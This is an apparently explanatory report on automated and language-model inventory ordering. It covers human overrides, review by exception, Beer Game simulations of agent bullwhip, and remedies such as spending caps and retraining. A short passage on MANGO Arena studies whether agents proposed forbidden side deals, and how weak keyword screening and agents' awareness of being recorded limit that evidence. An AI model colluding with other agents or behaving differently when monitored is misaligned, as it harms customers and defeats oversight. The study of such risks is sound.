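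An employee types a request, such as a November sales plan for the computer department. The system classifies the request and splits it into tasks. It writes database queries to fetch past sales, then writes code to analyse the data one simple operation at a time, such as filtering or grouping rows. After each task, it revises the list of remaining tasks. It then gives the employee a plan with the supporting evidence.

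Qi and colleagues report that staff spent about 40 per cent less time each week processing and analysing data, and that the rate at which stock was available to fill orders rose by 2 to 3 per cent. The share of plans within 5 per cent of the actual result rose by 22 per cent. If half the plans were that accurate before, the share could now be 61 per cent if the rise is relative, or 72 per cent if it is in percentage points. All these changes are measured against the previous level, not a randomly chosen control group, so a calmer season or better forecasts might explain part of the gain.

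Employees play a much larger part at JD.com than in Amazon's trial, where the learned model set quantities for thousands of products every week. JD.com's staff choose the question and can read the steps, so they may notice a strange plan before anyone buys anything. That protection depends on how carefully they read, and they now spend 40 per cent less time with the data. Neither JD.com result provides much evidence about language models that place orders themselves.

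### What a wrong order cost Nike

In June 2000 Nike began using demand-planning software from i2 Technologies to help decide what its factories should make. The software, an older kind of forecasting and planning system, called for thousands too many Air Garnett shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans, which were selling well.

In February 2001, about eight months after the start, Nike told investors that the trouble would cost it around $100 million in sales, or about 1 per cent of annual revenue. Its share price fell by about a fifth, and shareholders sued. i2 replied that Nike had customised the software too heavily and introduced it too fast.

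Nobody was hurt and no machine broke. Factories made the shoes correctly, so an inspector on the production line would have found nothing wrong. A trial like Amazon's, with the new software planning a few hundred shoes while staff planned the rest as before, would probably have exposed the errors at a fraction of the cost. The trial would have taken months, because factories need that long to make and ship the shoes.

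### Who checks a buying policy

Amazon claims that a learned model earns more than its existing system on ordinary products in ordinary times. The evidence for this is in one way stronger than the evidence for Aurora's trucks, because a randomised trial can measure the effect on sales within months. There is little evidence on how the model handles shortages.

At Amazon, the people who develop a supply-chain policy and the business managers it affects decide from the evidence whether to launch it or go back, according to *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026). A change in buying takes weeks to show up in revenue, and the results often conflict. In one experiment the paper describes, the right decision depended on how much Amazon was willing to invest for a given improvement in customers' experience. The paper proposes a method that makes such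 trade-offs explicit, but managers still have to agree on them. Learning the trade-offs from past decisions would copy past mistakes.

Amazon's papers are unusually frank, but its data are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests. Xie and colleagues leave out many details of Alibaba's system for confidentiality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the Alibaba paper the clearest public case of a learned policy running a whole replenishment operation, but notes that the evidence comes from the company and has not been independently audited.

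No US regulator has to approve a buying policy before a company uses it. Financial auditors check that a listed company's inventory exists and is worth what the accounts say, so they can detect a bad policy only after the goods have piled up. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, must assess the risks of their systems, but the standard includes no test that an ordering model must pass. The Federal Trade Commission had the legal power to demand Amazon's documents about the shortages, but its study was about competition and came after the event.

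The retailer bears most of the cost of a failure, but suppliers bear some if they made goods to meet a forecast that proved too high. In Britain the Groceries Supply Code of Practice, which covers toiletries and has applied to Amazon since 2022, requires large retailers to compensate suppliers for forecasting errors. A retailer does not have to pay if it made the forecast in good faith and with due care after consulting the supplier, or if the contract exempts it. Backtests and trial results would be the natural evidence of due care, but only the retailer has them.

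## People who may overrule an ordering system

A retailer that doesn't fully trust its ordering software can let buyers overrule it. This helps only if buyers can tell a bad decision from a good one, which researchers have tested in shops, warehouses and a classroom.

### Vetoes at a car-parts chain

An American chain of car-parts shops used software to forecast demand for each part in each shop and flag poor sellers for removal from the shelves. The software did not set order quantities. Buyers at head office could keep a flagged part, and they did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

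*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial on more than 30,000 products. The chain followed the merchants' vetoes in some shops and ignored them in a randomly chosen group of others. Profit was 5.77 per cent lower in the shops where it followed the vetoes.

For new products, though, the vetoes raised profit by more than 23 per cent. A new part has no sales history for software to learn from, but merchants could ask its supplier, who already knew how many car dealers were buying for warranty repairs. The vetoes reduced profit on older parts, which were the majority. If new products brought in 5 per cent of the chain's profit, letting merchants overrule the software only on new products would raise total profit by about 1.2 per cent.

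The trial measured average profit over a year, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters like Nike's. Merchants might still be worth having as insurance against these, but if their vetoes cost 5.77 per cent of profit every year and prevented one disaster a decade, that disaster would have to cost more than 58 per cent of a year's profit to justify the vetoes. Asking merchants only about decisions large enough to cause a disaster would be much cheaper.

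### Correcting the forecast instead

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied merchants at a chain of spare-parts shops who could step in earlier, by changing the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher than when the algorithm ran without them.

Neither trial directly compared correcting a system's inputs with overriding its decisions, so something else may explain their opposite results. Correcting inputs may still be the better approach, because a merchant who hears that a new part is selling well can raise the forecast and let the algorithm work out what that means for each shop.

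Even a merchant with good information can make a forecast worse by adjusting it too far. Suppose the forecast is 100 units and the merchant raises it to 110. If customers buy 105, both forecasts are off by five. If they buy 104, the original forecast was closer. An adjustment therefore helps only if more than half of it was needed. Based on figures in Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, for every 10 units by which merchants moved a forecast, the original had been off by about 8.7 units in that direction on average.

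Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the gross margin each had earned the year before, and the top fifth accounted for about 97 per cent of the net gain in profit from the merchants' adjustments. In the bottom half, the adjustments made little difference or slightly reduced profit. The merchants still changed about 80 per cent of the forecasts for established products, and they changed those for low earners almost as often as those for high earners. Because the ranking uses the previous year's figures, a retailer could use it to decide in advance where merchants should spend their time.

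Other forecasters seem to do less well. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large. This fits a seminar abstract from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022), which describes shop managers who tended to inflate the quantities an automatic system recommended. They also put off recommended orders and placed orders when the system recommended none.

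### Why people depart from the software

People sometimes override an ordering system because they are under pressure. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of one product category at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode 48 per cent of the software's recommendations about which shops should stock which parts. The researchers judged that managers wrongly overrode the software in 38 per cent of all decisions, so about one override in five was justified. In another 10 per cent of decisions, managers should have overridden the software but didn't.

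The retailer supplied both its own shops and independent ones. When managers overrode the software, they cut the stock 7 per cent of the time for company shops and 37 per cent of the time for independent shops. The rate was higher for independent shops because their owners worried about cash and suspected that the recommendations were a sales ploy. Managers often gave in to them and left out parts that would probably have sold.

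In other cases people know about a cost that the software leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 combinations of item and shop at a supermarket chain. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, which improved on the automatic system because it did not account for the work of handling deliveries in the shop. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same stock.

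In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers in Alibaba's warehouses also departed from their software's instructions, for 5.8 per cent of packages. Some had found a better way to pack the box, while others couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions exactly. Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

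A packer finds out within seconds that a bottle won't fit, but a buyer who rejects an order waits weeks for the result and never sees what the rejected order would have done. The company can learn whether the buyer was right only by running a trial.

### Buyers, formulas and language models

A language model can give a buyer written reasons for an order, which might make bad orders easier to spot. Baek and colleagues tested this with people.

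The experiments without people also included a fourth method, in which the model estimated demand and delivery times and the formula calculated the order from those estimates. This method scored 0.501 overall, below the 0.538 of the model that saw the formula's recommendation and made the final decision.

When deliveries always took the same time, the fourth method worked best, because the model detected changes in demand and the formula did the arithmetic. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) found a similar advantage in dividing the work this way. Their language model asked a manager about the business and passed the answers to conventional software. This cut costs by 32.1 per cent compared with letting an older model, GPT-4o, decide alone. A language model simulated the managers in that test, so it did not measure how well people review orders.

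The ranking changed when one order in four never arrived. The formula alone scored 0.154 and the fourth method 0.218, while the model that made the final decision scored 0.385. The formula keeps counting a lost order as stock on its way. With the shampoo shop's target of 20, if an order of 9 units were lost, the shop would restock to only 11 until someone corrected the record.

In the human part of the study, 69 people in a classroom played up to three ordering games built from real sales data, with a different kind of help in each. The score is profit as a share of what a buyer would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

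| Who decides the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Same model, with optional advice from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People improved on both the formula and the model when they made the final decision. Occasional advice didn't help. In the game with lost orders, players raised their orders when the model hadn't accounted for a missing shipment. In a game about a blazer, they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached.

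The average could have risen because weak players copied the model while strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the minimum share of people who did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. Suppose the better of those two solo scores is below 0.5 for 80 people in 100, but only 20 in 100 score below 0.5 when they work with the model. Then at least 60 in 100 must have gained from the combination. For the real scores, the minimums were 60, 30 and 36 per cent in the three games, with wide margins of error. The average gain over the better solo score was clear in only one game.

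These results are much more favourable to human review than those of the car-parts trial, but the players had an easier job. Each looked after one product at a time and could read the model's reasons before every order, while the 24 merchants in the forecast trial had an average of about 730 products each. The formula also had visible weaknesses, such as waiting for a shipment that would never come. Baek and colleagues add that stronger models could narrow or reverse the advantage of giving a person the final decision.

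### How much software decides alone

Most survey figures on this come from companies that sell planning software or advice about it. RELEX (2026), a software company, published a survey of 514 supply-chain leaders that the research firm Researchscape ran in January 2026. Of these, 54 per cent preferred AI to make recommendations and people to make the final decision, and 10 per cent said they would trust AI to make fully independent decisions.

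That 10 per cent measures an opinion, and the description of that opinion has since changed. In June, RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) described the same 10 per cent as already trusting AI with critical decisions without review, and later as comfortable with AI making some decisions alone. It also said that autonomous decision-making remains rare and that the real returns will come from automation.

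Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on planning, surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025. In *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, Garro, Caffrey and colleagues (2026) report that 7 per cent of those leaders counted generative AI or AI agents among the technologies that had delivered the most value, while 74 per cent named dashboards and reporting. They call fully autonomous planning an aspiration and found that even advanced adopters keep people involved. For transport, IT Supply Chain's *Beyond automation* reports that 1 per cent of shippers use advanced autonomous decision-making, but does not name the survey behind the figure.

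In mid-2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software across industries. It reported that 15 per cent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, a figure that does not separate managers who were only considering agents from those already using them (Gartner, 2025). In May 2026 a Gartner analyst said that few even of the leading supply-chain organisations had truly embedded AI in their core operations (Gartner, 2026).

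Gartner forecasts much more autonomy than it finds today. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would resolve 60 per cent of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. IT Supply Chain quotes another Gartner prediction, that half of supply-chain software will include autonomous decision-making by 2030, though companies may leave the feature switched off.

The surveys may also understate how many orders go out unreviewed, because they count companies rather than decisions. Alibaba would count as one of the 514 responses to RELEX's survey, even though a single learned policy there sets orders for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A company that lets a simple order-up-to rule send its orders automatically could also truthfully answer that it doesn't let AI make decisions.

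### 167 hours a day

Suppose a retailer's software produces 20,000 order lines a day, each for one product at one shop or warehouse, and a buyer spends 30 seconds on each line.

20,000 × 30 seconds = 600,000 seconds ≈ 167 hours

Spending 30 seconds on each line would take 21 people a full day without breaks. One person would have 1.4 seconds per line. Thirty seconds is long enough to compare an order with last month's sales but too short to phone a supplier, which is how the car-parts merchants got information the software didn't have.

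Overloaded reviewers sometimes override a system's recommendations instead of approving them all, but neither habit amounts to review. IESE Business School describes a study of the fashion retailer Zara, whose managers were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's recommendations when they had too many to check.

Review by exception makes the job manageable because the buyer checks only the lines the software flags. If it flags 2 per cent of 20,000 lines, the buyer has 400 to check, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. The other 19,600 go out unseen, so the buyer will miss any error the software doesn't flag.

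Suppose 200 of the 20,000 lines are badly wrong, and 120 of those are among the 400 flagged. The buyer finds that 30 per cent of the flagged lines are wrong and corrects them, while the other 80 bad lines go out. Then an update makes the software too confident, and it flags only 200 lines, 60 of them bad. The buyer still finds that 30 per cent are wrong and finishes in half the time, so the review seems more efficient. But 140 bad lines now go out instead of 80.

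This can easily happen when the same model chooses an order and judges whether it is unusual. If the model wrongly treats a lost shipment as late, it will order too little and also rate that order as routine. A rule outside the model, such as requiring a person to approve orders above a spending threshold, avoids this problem but catches only the errors it was written for. In the earlier example of a six-week shortage, the learned policy ordered too little, so a limit on large orders would not have caught the mistake. A flag for orders at half their usual size would have gone off in week 4, in time for a buyer to prevent the second gap on the shelf.

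Some ordering errors appear only when someone compares many orders with what the products cost to hold, because each order might look sensible to a buyer. When Baek and colleagues made a lost sale cost the same as holding an unsold unit for one period, a buyer should have wanted stock left over about half the time. The language model working alone had stock left over in 74 per cent of periods. When a lost sale cost 19 times as much as holding a unit, the figure was only 76 per cent.

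To find bad lines that the flags miss, the retailer could have buyers check a random sample of unflagged lines. Checking 300 a day takes two and a half hours. Over 20 working days, buyers would find about 24 bad lines before the update and about 42 after it, a large enough rise to prompt questions.

The sample works only if buyers recognise bad orders, and the car-parts merchants often didn't. A retailer can also test its buyers' judgement by ignoring their overrides in a few randomly chosen shops and comparing profits there with those in its other shops.

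## Language-model agents in a simulated supply chain

A company that lets a language model place orders without a buyer's review has to test the model first. Researchers have done much of this testing in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to explain production swings at General Electric.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory that supply beer to customers. Each week every player receives a delivery, ships beer to the firm below and decides how much to order from the firm above. The factory instead decides how much to brew. Players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Storing beer costs money, and running out usually costs more.

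Delays make the game hard. In the version that *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to come back. Every firm starts with 12 kegs in stock and 4 more at each stage of the pipeline. In the classic game, customers buy 4 kegs a week at first, then switch without warning to 8 a week for the rest of the game.

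### Ordering the same beer twice

Suppose a retailer wants 12 cases of beer left on the shelf each week, and its wholesaler always delivers in full four weeks after an order. In week 1, demand rises from 4 cases a week to 8. A careless buyer orders the week's sales plus any shortfall on the shelf, and ignores the beer already on order. A careful buyer uses the order-up-to policy, which counts the beer on order as well as the beer on the shelf toward a target. This buyer raises the target from 28 cases to 44, enough to cover four weeks at the new rate and leave 12 on the shelf.

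| Week | Careless: stock | Careless: order | Careful: stock | Careful: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 24 | −4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 48 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Both buyers run out of beer in week 4, because nothing they order can arrive before week 5. The careless buyer keeps reordering the same missing beer. It buys 104 cases in six weeks, compared with the careful buyer's 64, and has the extra 40 on the shelf by week 10. It then orders nothing until week 15.

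The wholesaler sees orders climb to 24 and then fall to zero while customers buy a steady 8. If the wholesaler also ignores its supply line, its own orders to the distributor swing even more, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

The careful buyer also orders 24 cases once, three times what customers bought that week. That order is correct, because a supply line carrying 8 cases a week holds 16 more than one carrying 4. Good ordering therefore produces some amplification, so a fair test has to compare an agent's amplification with that of a sensible ordering rule.

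In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) traced the swings in the beer game to players who did not fully count beer they had already ordered. The bullwhip effect remained even when later experimenters told players the pattern of demand.

Language models also give too little weight to goods already on order. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek and GPT models play the beer distribution game 32 times in each of several arrangements, with random but stable demand. Order swings grew larger further up the chain in every arrangement, and the agents gave less weight to beer on its way than to beer in stock. Replacing one upstream player with a stronger model lowered that firm's costs but raised the costs of the whole chain. A company that upgrades its ordering agent could therefore cut its own costs while raising those of its suppliers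 and customers.

### Agents against students

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported that agents could now run a supply chain, "at least in the lab". Their best arrangement had costs 67 per cent lower than those of teams of undergraduates at Georgia Tech. In 2026 the group published a longer technical paper that raised the figure to 80 per cent.

In these games, copies of one model ran all four firms. Each week, each copy received figures for its firm's stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. Firms paid 0.50 a week for each case in stock and 1.00 a week for each case they owed.

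The 80 per cent figure comes from a 20-week game in which student teams averaged a cost of 3,207 and the best agents 652. Those agents were told what customers were buying and given a spending cap, but the same model without either had a cost of 728, so most of the gain came from the model. The paper's text attributes these results to Qwen-3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, but its detailed cost table labels them Qwen2.5 3B. GPT-5 mini, without help, had a cost of 2,142, a third less than the students. The older GPT-4o mini had a cost of 7,093.

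The student average is a poor guide to how a typical student team performed. The 11 teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735. Seven of the teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average, so the model beat the student average mainly by avoiding very high costs. The student average also excludes a team with a cost of 208,920, which favors the students in the comparison.

Jiang and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. In a human experiment they use for comparison, the average variance of orders was 8,434 but the median was 20. For the older of their two DeepSeek models, the average was 39 and the median 19. The typical human and agent teams were about equally steady, but a few human teams with very erratic orders raised the human average.

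The 2026 paper describes its agents as matching or exceeding human experts, but its human benchmark is undergraduates playing a classroom game. A professional planner would also have software. The paper's cost tables compare the models with the students and with each other, but not with an ordering formula, which is what a company would replace.

### Thirty runs of the same game

To see how reliable the agents were, the group had each model play a 25-week game 30 times, with the same instructions and customer purchases each time.

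| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. A company has only one run for each product, but it may have thousands of products. If it used such agents for 1,000 products and the runs were independent, about 30 products would have a run as bad as the worst in 30.

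Thirty runs are also too few to rank models with similar means. The standard error of GPT-5 mini's mean is about 320, so its lead of 99 over Llama 4 Maverick could easily be due to chance.

Student teams varied more than the agents did. The six that count towards the 25-week benchmark scored between 1,583 and 14,755, with a standard deviation of about 90 per cent of the mean. Their scores average 6,239, though the paper prints 6,739. But these scores compare different teams, and no team can play the same game 30 times with no memory of the earlier ones, so they don't show how consistent a person would be.

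### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect is about one run. It compares how much a firm's orders vary from week to week with how much its customer's orders do. The 2026 paper defines agent bullwhip by comparing the same week across many runs with identical demand. For firm k in week t, the ratio is

Ψ = (variance of firm k's order across runs) ÷ (variance across runs of the order from the firm below)

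Agent bullwhip occurs when this ratio is above 1. Suppose customers buy 8 cases in week 15 of every run, and three runs produce these orders:

| Firm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Variance | Ratio to firm below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.67 | |
| Wholesaler | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Distributor | 2 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 9 |

The variance of orders grows 36 times (4 × 9) from retailer to distributor. Variance uses squared differences, so the orders spread six times as widely. The retailer's orders vary by 1 case either side of 8, and the distributor's vary by 6. Someone who tested only the retailer's agent would find its orders very steady.

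The paper also applies the term to growth in variance over time. If the wholesaler's three orders in week 16 were 5, 8 and 11, their variance would be 6, which is 2.25 times the previous week's variance.

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The differences between runs also grew over the weeks for each firm. An early difference of a case or two changes the stock, the backlog and the supply line, and the agent responds to those changed figures the following week. A formula can produce the ordinary bullwhip effect but not agent bullwhip, the growth in differences between runs, because it always gives the same order for the same figures.

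### Demand or decisions?

When a factory's orders vary, part of the variation comes from customers and part from the agents. The paper separates them with a standard result, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance across runs within each pattern

Suppose demand is equally likely to be quiet or busy. In quiet times the agents order 4 or 8 with equal probability, and in busy times 10 or 14. The average orders are 6 and 12, which gives a demand-driven variance of 9. In each case, orders are 2 above or below their average, which gives a decision-driven variance of 4. The total variance is 13.

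The usual cures for the bullwhip effect, such as smoother forecasts and sharing sales data, mostly reduce the 9 that comes from changes in customer demand. To isolate the part that comes from the agents' decisions, the researchers held customer demand at 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences grew towards the factory.

A simple model in the paper, which treats each agent as an order-up-to policy with a random weekly shock to its target, suggests how fast this can happen. A shock of one extra case makes the firm order one more this week and one fewer the next, so shocks with variance σ² add at least 2σ² to the variance of its orders. Every firm further up then multiplies that variance by at least

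Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, and λ is the forecast's weight on the latest order. With θ = 4 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If the shocks at all four firms have a variance of 1, the factory's decision-driven variance is at least 2 × (1 + 3.3 + 11.0 + 36.3), or about 103, so shocks of about one case become swings of about ten cases.

In the model, a smoother forecast (λ = 0.02) lowers the minimum amplification of demand variance from 120 to 1.9, but it lowers the minimum decision-driven variance only from 103 to 10. The model lets firms return beer, which the game doesn't, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of real swings.

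### Why voting didn't help

To reduce the effect of the agent's randomness, the group drew 10 answers for each order and used the most common one, then repeated the experiment with 100 answers. The runs still differed widely, and using the median answer gave similar results.

The paper's explanation is that the models have no stable ordering policy, so more samples repeat the same bad reasoning. This can't fully explain the variation between runs, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would produce identical runs. Near-ties may account for the rest, since voting would steady decisions on which most samples agree but do little for close ones. If 90 of 100 answers are 8, the vote gives 8 in every run. If the answers split evenly between 8 and 12, the vote can go either way, and the difference then travels up the chain.

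### A cap and a training course

A spending cap worked much better than voting. The group limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. In the 25-week game, the cap cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent, and reduced the standard deviation from 26 to 12 per cent of the mean. In the shorter game, the same kind of cap cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick's by 41 per cent.

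But the group knew total demand when it set the cap. Customers bought 184 cases over 25 weeks, so each agent could buy twice that, or 368. A planner who expected demand to stay at 4 cases a week, or 100 in total, would have set the cap at 200, leaving little room to fill a longer supply line.

The other remedy was further training by reinforcement learning. Qwen-3 4B played batches of complete games with random demand. After each batch, the training method compared the costs that followed each decision with those that followed the same firm's decisions in the same week of the other games, and made the cheaper decisions more likely. The group then tested the model on the classic jump in demand from 4 to 8, again with 30 runs.

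| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| After training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

After training, the worst run cost less than the average run had before. This is good evidence that training can remove much of the instability, at least in a game with the same firms, delays and costs as the training games.

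For this result, the group trained one shared model on the experience of all four firms. When it trained a separate model for each firm on only that firm's games and costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The paper concludes that good training needs cost data from the whole chain. But the shared model learned best when the training scored each firm on its own costs, so pooling the experience may have mattered more than how the group measured success.

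Either way, this is a problem for real supply chains, where the four stages are usually run by separate companies that don't show each other their costs. A retailer that owns its warehouses could train one model for its own stages, but a shampoo factory and the shops it supplies probably couldn't train one together. Each could train a model only on its own, which is the kind of training that failed.

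Less sensitive information is easier to share. When every agent knew the customers' current demand, costs fell by about 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped older models, but newer ones did worse than with current demand alone. Information about stock and supply lines also often increased the swings in orders, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that sharing stock information steadied orders for all the models they tested. The two groups used different prompts and mostly different models, so a company can't assume that either result will hold for its own agents.

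### MANGO Arena

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three newer small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in a supply chain adapted from a different classroom game. A retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier each start with $2,500 and 24 units. Customers want 12 units a period, give or take 3, and an order normally arrives three periods after a firm places it. Firms can't borrow or order more than 60 units at a time, and they lose any sale they can't fill at once.

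Each model played six games of 12 periods. In half of the games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. The agents learned of the fire only when it happened, whereas Joo and colleagues gave their agents advance warning of typhoons. Amar also ran two written rules, the order-up-to policy and a "pass-through" rule that orders whatever the firm's own customer just ordered. The table gives the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

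| | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Order-up-to | 5.8 | 7.1 | 41 | 120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130 | 179 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52 | 110 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13 | 85 |

The models' ratios of order variance to demand variance run from 7 to 179, which means that orders swung about 2.6 to 13 times as widely as demand. The order-up-to policy also produced large ratios, and DeepSeek's 179 looks less alarming beside the policy's 120. Luna's orders were steadier than the policy's at the supplier in both conditions.

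The pass-through rule produced the smallest swings and filled all customer demand. It worked because demand stayed near 12. In the earlier beer example, where demand doubles, it would have left the retailer permanently four cases behind.

Amar traces most of the agents' amplification to ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 per cent of their decisions. One typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. Those orders have a standard deviation of about 9.5 units, although customer demand rarely strayed more than 3 units from its average. The game has no fixed cost per delivery that would justify batching. The chain's total score was also lower with the agents than with the written rules in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

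### Rules and side deals

Amar's agents mostly kept to the rules. The software blocked 9 of the three models' 864 decisions, and 8 of those were orders the firm couldn't afford.

The agents could also post public messages, and the rules forbade side payments and agreements that hurt customers. No agent proposed a side deal involving money. Most messages shared orders, stock levels or forecasts, which the rules allowed.

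Finding no proposals in 18 games is only weak evidence that such agents won't collude. By the 3/N rule used earlier for crashes, the true rate could still be as high as about one game in six, even if the screening caught every proposal. The screening searched for keywords, and Amar doesn't know how many proposals it would miss. The agents also knew that the organiser recorded violations, and the game gave them no way to transfer money.

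### Failed calls and reruns

The first version of Amar's results included orders that no agent had decided to place. DeepSeek failed to return a usable answer in 22 of 288 decisions because its output hit a length limit, and Luna failed in 8 because the service refused requests that came too fast. The software recorded each failure as an order of zero and as a broken rule, so the results overstated the swings and violations in the agents' real decisions.

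Amar raised the length limit and slowed the requests. DeepSeek still failed seven times because it used up the entire limit on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. Long and colleagues had a similar problem in 2025, when two models failed to reply in the required format more than a quarter of the time.

A failed call, which a researcher would treat as a measurement error, is also a hazard for a shop. A supplier that receives no order can't tell whether the agent judged the stock sufficient or crashed, and the shelf empties a few days later in either case. A shop's software should alert someone when an agent gives no answer. This alert is easy to build and worth testing before the first real order.

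Amar then reran the games with the same demand and prompts. In the fire games, Luna had no failed calls in either round, so the differences between the rounds come from the model's own variation.

| Demand pattern | Retailer, run 1 | Retailer, run 2 | Factory, run 1 | Factory, run 2 | Supplier, run 1 | Supplier, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
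| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The supplier's ratio for the first pattern changed by a factor of 17, while the retailer's ratios hardly changed. Agent bullwhip would look like this, though this result came from a different game with a newer model.

The reruns also overturned one of Amar's own findings. In the second round, the fire seemed to multiply Luna's factory ratio by about six, from 17 to 99. In the first round, the ratio was 64 without the fire and 60 with it, though failed calls affected some of the games without a fire. Three demand patterns were too few to show how a fire affects Luna. In both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the pass-through rule, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the order-up-to policy.

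### One order at a time

A simpler test gives the model a single ordering decision with a known best answer. In the newsvendor problem, a seller buys stock once, sells it for one day and throws away what is left. Suppose a newspaper costs $3 and sells for $12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A missed sale loses $9 of profit and an unsold paper loses $3, so the best order is 75 papers, enough to cover demand 75 per cent of the time (9 ÷ (9 + 3)).

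People tend to order too close to the average, here 50. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured this with an anchoring factor, α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

A model with α = 0 orders 75 papers, and one with α = 1 orders 50. GPT-4.1 had an α of about 0.4, equivalent to ordering 65. GPT-4o had an α of 1 under one wording of the task. DeepSeek-V3's α was nearly 1.4, equivalent to ordering 41, so it moved away from the best answer. Asking Qwen-2.5 to reflect more carefully reduced its α from 0.7 to about 0.26. The models were less prone than people to chase the previous day's demand.

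Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring at all, yet it had the worst bullwhip effect of the five models when Zhao and colleagues put them in the Beer Game. A model that understands the value of one order may still lose track of a supply line, so a company can't infer from a good score on single decisions that an agent will behave well in a chain. (Zhao and colleagues measure the bullwhip effect with standard deviations, so their scores can't be set beside Amar's.)

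### Stronger models

Nearly all these experiments used small or older models. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 current models, including some of the strongest. In each of 859 runs, a model managed the buying desk of a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days.

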